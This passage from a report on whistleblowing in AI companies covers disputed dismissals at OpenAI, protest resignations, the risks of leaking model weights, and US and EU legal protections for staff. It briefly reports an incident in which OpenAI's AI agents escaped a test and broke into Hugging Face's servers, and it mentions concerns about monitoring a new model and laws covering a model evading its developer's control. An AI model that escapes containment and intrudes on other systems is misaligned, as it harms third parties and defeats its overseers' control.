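A written policy is also a poor guide to how a company treats critics. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Meta obtained an order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical book about the company. According to a review of company records by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a British member of Parliament said she faced a $50,000 fine each time she breached the order. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. The same review describes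 repeated conflicts between Google and staff who raised ethical or scientific objections, including several dismissals that the company often presented as security or academic disputes.

In July 2025, anonymous xAI insiders gave Business Insider internal documents about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train the company's Grok model. They worried about what xAI might do with their likenesses. This was partly a dispute about their own working conditions, so it is only loosely comparable to a leak made for reasons of conscience.

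The index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C minus, Meta a D plus and xAI an F. These grades cover company structure as well as whistleblowing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around 1 October 2026, less than nine months after its revised policy took effect. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was its technical point of contact at OpenAI. The third person dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

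OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

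The three denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. They also denied being the source of a September news article about whether anyone could still effectively monitor the company's new Astra model. In separate posts, each described the reason OpenAI had given.

| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
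| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

Some of these details come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a Fortune commentary by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, including Karl Koch, who leads AIWI. They point out that OpenAI's president had just signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and they argue that the dismissals show why voluntary oversight is dangerous. That argument relies on the researchers' account, which OpenAI disputes. It also fits Wang's case poorly, because the reason she reports for her dismissal had nothing to do with evaluators.

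Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, which the company had not published when the commentary appeared on 12 October. Korbak says he was given the reason for his dismissal only verbally, so he has no document to compare with OpenAI's public statements. Employers often have legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, so the lack of published evidence doesn't show that the allegations were false.

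Even if the researchers' account is accurate, OpenAI's policy may not have protected them. The policy lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company first, but its examples are regulators, law enforcement agencies and legislators, and METR is a private organisation. OpenAI decided both what Korbak could share with METR and whether he had gone too far. Aschenbrenner's dispute was similar, since it concerned a document that had gone to outside researchers. In both cases, the company could treat as a leak what a safety researcher might consider ordinary work.

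With clear written rules for contact with evaluators, the company could protect its secrets and employees could show that they had followed the rules. The three researchers also worried about METR, fearing that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with outside auditors or giving them less access.

They wrote that the dismissals and OpenAI's statements about them had left colleagues "afraid to speak". They have an interest in saying so, but the risk is real whether or not the alleged violations occurred. A colleague who knows only that the company dismissed three safety staff, one of them after working closely with an evaluator, may reasonably hesitate to use the Integrity Line.

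### Resigning and speaking out

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill. He then gave a television interview, and The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October.

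Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic's framework restricts non-disparagement agreements that might discourage such statements, though a senior researcher may feel freer to make them than a new employee.

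People with security clearances can also resign and criticise a policy, as Annelle Sheline did over Gaza, but their objections may depend on facts the public doesn't know. Coxon could object to the race to build more powerful AI without disclosing a secret, because the public already knew that companies were racing. Snowden could have resigned in 2012 and said that he opposed mass surveillance. But he could not lawfully have told anyone outside the authorised channels that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records, and without that fact few people would have had a reason to listen.

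This freedom probably removes some of the pressure to leak. Someone who wants a public debate about AI can start one by resigning, or by signing an open letter and keeping their job. It helps less when an employee's concern is about an unreleased model or an undisclosed accident. OpenAI (2026) states that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. That employee's position is closer to Snowden's, although breaking a confidentiality agreement is much less dangerous than breaking the Espionage Act.

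When an employee resigns in protest, the company also loses a critic who could see its internal evidence. Coxon can still describe what he knew in September 2026, but he can't check whether Anthropic's next model is safer.

### Why leaking weights is different

No one has publicly accused any of the people in these disputes of stealing model weights. Copying weights out of the systems where they are meant to stay would differ from leaking documents, even if the motive were the same.

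A document can be evidence of wrongdoing, and a journalist can publish one page of it with the names blacked out. A model's weights are an enormous set of numbers, and someone reading them would learn very little. They would serve as evidence only if outsiders ran the model, perhaps to prove that it had a dangerous ability the company had denied. An evaluator such as METR could test for that ability through supervised access, without anyone publishing the weights.

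Nobody can reliably recall leaked documents or a leaked model once they are online, but the model also remains usable. While a company runs a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with a copy that someone else holds, and that person can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, one of its language models, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but by then many people had copies.

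Leaked weights would also let anyone with suitable computers use a model, whereas the public would learn from a leaked report that the model existed. The Future of Life Institute's index describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The nearest government parallel is Joshua Schulte's leak of the CIA's hacking tools. Software makers can repair the flaws that a particular tool exploits, but a model can search for new ones.

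An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release would therefore defeat their own purpose by leaking its weights. Someone might still leak them because they believed no single company should control such a powerful system, or because, like Lemoine, they saw the model as a person. A reporting channel could do little for either, since the company would have to give up control of the model to satisfy them.

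Companies need technical barriers for this reason, but these can also affect honest reporters. Anthropic says two people must be involved in controlling access to its models, which makes theft by one person harder without requiring anyone to read staff messages. Under its framework, Anthropic also plans to keep comprehensive records of critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders". These searches could catch a thief, but an employee gathering evidence for a safety complaint might look much the same. In 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats one of its security standards had to withstand, reasoning that few employees could steal a model. It now recommends that developers of the most capable systems guard even against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

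## Legal protection for AI staff and contractors

OpenAI and Anthropic only promise not to punish staff who raise safety concerns, but California courts have been able to protect some of those staff since January 2026. AI laws can still fail in the ways Obama's 2012 directive did, by leaving out contractors or letting the employer make the final decision on a remedy. These laws differ most in how they treat someone who thinks a release is dangerous but can't name a law it breaks.

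### Whom California's SB 53 protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

The law gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from stolen model weights and deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would qualify, but an engineer who makes the models faster probably would not, even if the engineer saw the same test results.

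SB 53 does not mention contractors. California sometimes treats a person as an employee even if the company calls them a contractor, but someone in Snowden's position, employed by a separate firm, would normally have no claim against the AI company. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on the risks it covered.

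A covered employee can report a breach of the state's new AI transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve a breach of any law, but the threshold is high. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute materially to the harm by doing one of the following:

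- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes harm that builds up slowly over many incidents and any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". An employee who objected to an intelligence agency's lawful use of a model would therefore be in much the same position as an analyst who objected to lawful surveillance. But once a company counts as a frontier developer, staff can report dangers from any of its general-purpose models, including those it trained with less computing power.

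The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It must also show the reports and responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not show them to anyone the report accuses. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published policy promises monthly updates on safety concerns.

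If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. They must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment, and the company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. A judge decides the case. The Pentagon adopted much the same test for intelligence staff in 2013, but the agency head could reject the result. The court can order the company to stop the reprisal while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. When deciding whether to issue it, the court must consider whether the punishment would deter other covered employees from speaking up. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their legal fees.

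Staff outside the covered group can rely on an older law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for company staff, points out that section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects every employee based in the state who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency or a supervisor. SB 53 gives them more to report, because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would therefore protect an engineer who reported that the company had skipped a test its framework required, but not one who reported that the framework required too few tests.

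### The late amendments

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. According to a California Senate analysis, a major set of amendments dates from 5 September 2025, 24 days before Newsom signed the law. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) welcomed the secure internal channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights but, as its title indicates, found the protections inadequate overall.

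The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The official reasons for its limits are in the Act's findings, which favour "targeted interventions" and warn against burdening smaller companies. These are good reasons to exempt a start-up, but they don't explain why two employees of the same large company should have different rights. Lawmakers may have thought that risk staff would understand the evidence best and make fewer mistaken reports. That is plausible, but limiting protection to risk staff leaves out people who come across a danger while doing another job.

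### Dangers that no law forbids yet

The "Right to Warn" signatories objected that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that AI staff also need protection when they report a "substantial and specific danger". Its example is an employee who had foreseen that an OpenAI model would escape from a test and reach Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee for warning the government. SB 53 might not have helped, because the employee would have needed reason to expect mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

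The 1989 law for civil servants and the 2012 directive already protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Courts ask how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2010 a federal appeals court found that Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police, had met the standard without having to show that dozens of people would die. She had warned that there were too few officers on a busy parkway.

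The standard excludes speculative dangers, which could be a problem for AI staff. A researcher whose tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen has a specific danger to report. Someone who believes the race to build more powerful AI will probably end badly may be right, but a court could easily find that concern too general.

New York already applies this standard to private employers. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects workers who report an employer's activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. They can report it to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress, but they must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. The law covers self-employed contractors who work for the business. Claimants can win reinstatement and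 back pay, and either side can ask for a jury. An AI researcher in Manhattan therefore has broader protection than a colleague in San Francisco. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, but section 740 does not depend on it.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and the AI Act added its own rules to the list. According to Kodama and Chen, enforceable protection for reports of AI Act breaches was due to begin in August 2026 for employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. By December it should be in force through each member state's legislation.

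The directive covers contractors much better than SB 53 does. It protects self-employed people and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. They may report internally or go straight to a public authority, which must normally give feedback within three months. If they suffer reprisal after reporting, the employer must prove it acted for another reason.

They can also go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The European Court of Human Rights similarly treats public disclosure as a last resort. None of the American laws discussed here protects an AI company employee who gives confidential material to a newspaper.

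A person still needs to suspect a breach, but the AI Act makes that requirement easier to meet because it obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who thinks a release is too dangerous can therefore often argue that the company has failed in that duty, whereas in California the same release might break no rule.

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have also promised not to retaliate against anyone who learns of a systemic risk through work for the company and reports it to the competent authorities. The promise applies whether or not the risk involves a breach. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and must show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

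The European AI Office, which supervises these models, has an online tool that lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. An engineer in California could use it, but European law would probably not protect them against dismissal if they had an American employment contract.

### The proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. He said "too many people working in AI feel they're unable to speak up", according to Capitol Releases. The bill would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security, and reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board was about such lapses.

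Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employer as recipients of protected reports. According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not require staff to waive these rights or to take disputes to private arbitration.

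Sources disagree about how the bill treats contractors. PolicyRisk says the bill covers independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues write that a later version extends protection to contractors as well as employees. Both could be right if the later version also covers people employed by a contracting firm, who are not independent contractors. The final text should specify which contractors it covers, because the same ambiguity made Snowden's status under the 2012 directive unclear.

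The later version is an amendment that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted to the annual defence authorisation bill on 24 June 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that it was one of more than 500 amendments senators submitted that day and was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it was available for a vote but had not received one. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance. As of June 2026, the original bill had not moved since its referral to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

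Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft includes whistleblower protections, but it would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If the freeze applied to SB 53's employment rules, Californian staff could lose the right to monthly updates and other protections that the federal text might not replace. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

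In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that it has not passed.

Some AI staff may already have federal protection under the law for defence contractors, now section 4701 of title 10. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts with the Defense Department in 2025, so their staff became employees of defence contractors. The law covers reports of substantial and specific dangers, though a court might require the danger to be connected to the defence contract. The exclusion for intelligence work still applies. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to strengthen the law when a federal official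 orders the reprisal, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

### Trade secrets and bad reports

Companies have two main objections to broader protection. A safety report may contain details of a model's design or weaknesses that a competitor or hacker would want, and the government may not keep those details secure. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could also file a safety report first to make the dismissal look like retaliation.

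SB 53 partly answers both objections. It exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report to other officials. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, and a company can still discipline them for unrelated conduct. These rules won't stop every bad report or leak from the government, but a confidential report to one official puts far less at risk than a file sent to a newspaper.

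Federal law already protects people from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity, which Congress passed in 2016 as section 1833(b) of title 18, also protects people who include the secret in a sealed court filing. It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees.

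The words "violation of law" seriously limit the immunity for AI staff. Someone who tells an official about a dangerous but lawful release probably falls outside it. The immunity also protects only against trade-secret claims, so it does not stop an employer from dismissing the person, and the employer might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. It does not excuse someone who breaks into a system to obtain files.

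A person with a good claim to the immunity may still have to argue it in court. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus invoked the immunity, but a federal judge refused to dismiss the case at the start because Loftus had not yet shown that his purpose qualified.

### An employee and a contractor with the same concern

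Suppose a large developer in San Francisco plans to release a model in December 2026. Tests suggest it could help a novice make a biological weapon capable of killing hundreds of people. The company has followed its safety framework, reported the results honestly and concluded that its safeguards are good enough. Two people who worked on the tests disagree. One works on the company's risk team, and the other works for an outside testing firm. Neither company has a defence contract.

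| Recipient | Risk team employee | Testing firm's employee |
|---|---|---|
| The company | SB 53 protects a report to a manager or through the anonymous channel | Can raise the concern without revealing secrets to outsiders, but depends on the company's own promise not to retaliate |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 protects the report | No clear protection from dismissal; confidential details could lead to a lawsuit |
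| Congress | Protected only if Congress counts as "a federal authority", which SB 53 does not define | No clear protection |
| A journalist | No protection; can give an opinion without confidential facts, but may lose the job | The same |

The employee can speak to the attorney general safely, but the attorney general has no obvious power to stop a lawful release. The attorney general's most useful step may be to send the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, as SB 53 allows. The contractor may have seen the same evidence, but the contractor's safest course is to consult a lawyer before telling anyone outside the two companies.

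If the company had skipped a test that its framework required, the contractor could report a suspected breach of SB 53 to the attorney general, and section 1102.5 would forbid the testing firm to dismiss them for it. The trade-secret immunity would cover the confidential details. The AI company could still stop giving the firm work, and the contractor might lose the job anyway.

Moving the original case to New York would help the employee and a self-employed tester whom the AI company had hired directly. The employee could also report the danger to Congress, even though the danger broke no law. The testing firm's employee would have a weaker claim, because section 740 concerns the activities of a person's own employer.

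| Law | Who has protection | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 directive | Intelligence agency employees; contractors' clearances at most | Yes, if substantial and specific | Supervisors, inspectors general and other listed officials; Congress through the 1998 procedure | A recommendation that the agency head can reject |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks; no contractors | Yes, above the catastrophic threshold | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Lawsuit, court order and legal fees |
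| New York, section 740 | Employees and self-employed contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Supervisors and public bodies, including Congress | Lawsuit, reinstatement and back pay |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, the self-employed and contractors' staff | Usually no, but the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks makes many dangers reportable | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | National courts; employer must justify its action |
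| Trade-secret immunity | Employees and contractors | No | Officials and lawyers, in confidence | Defence to trade-secret claims only |
| S. 1792 and the defence bill amendment (proposals) | Employees; contractors, though sources differ on how far S. 1792 covers them | Yes, if substantial and specific | Congress, the Justice Department and the employer, under S. 1792 | Labor Department complaint, then federal court; reinstatement and double back pay, under S. 1792 |
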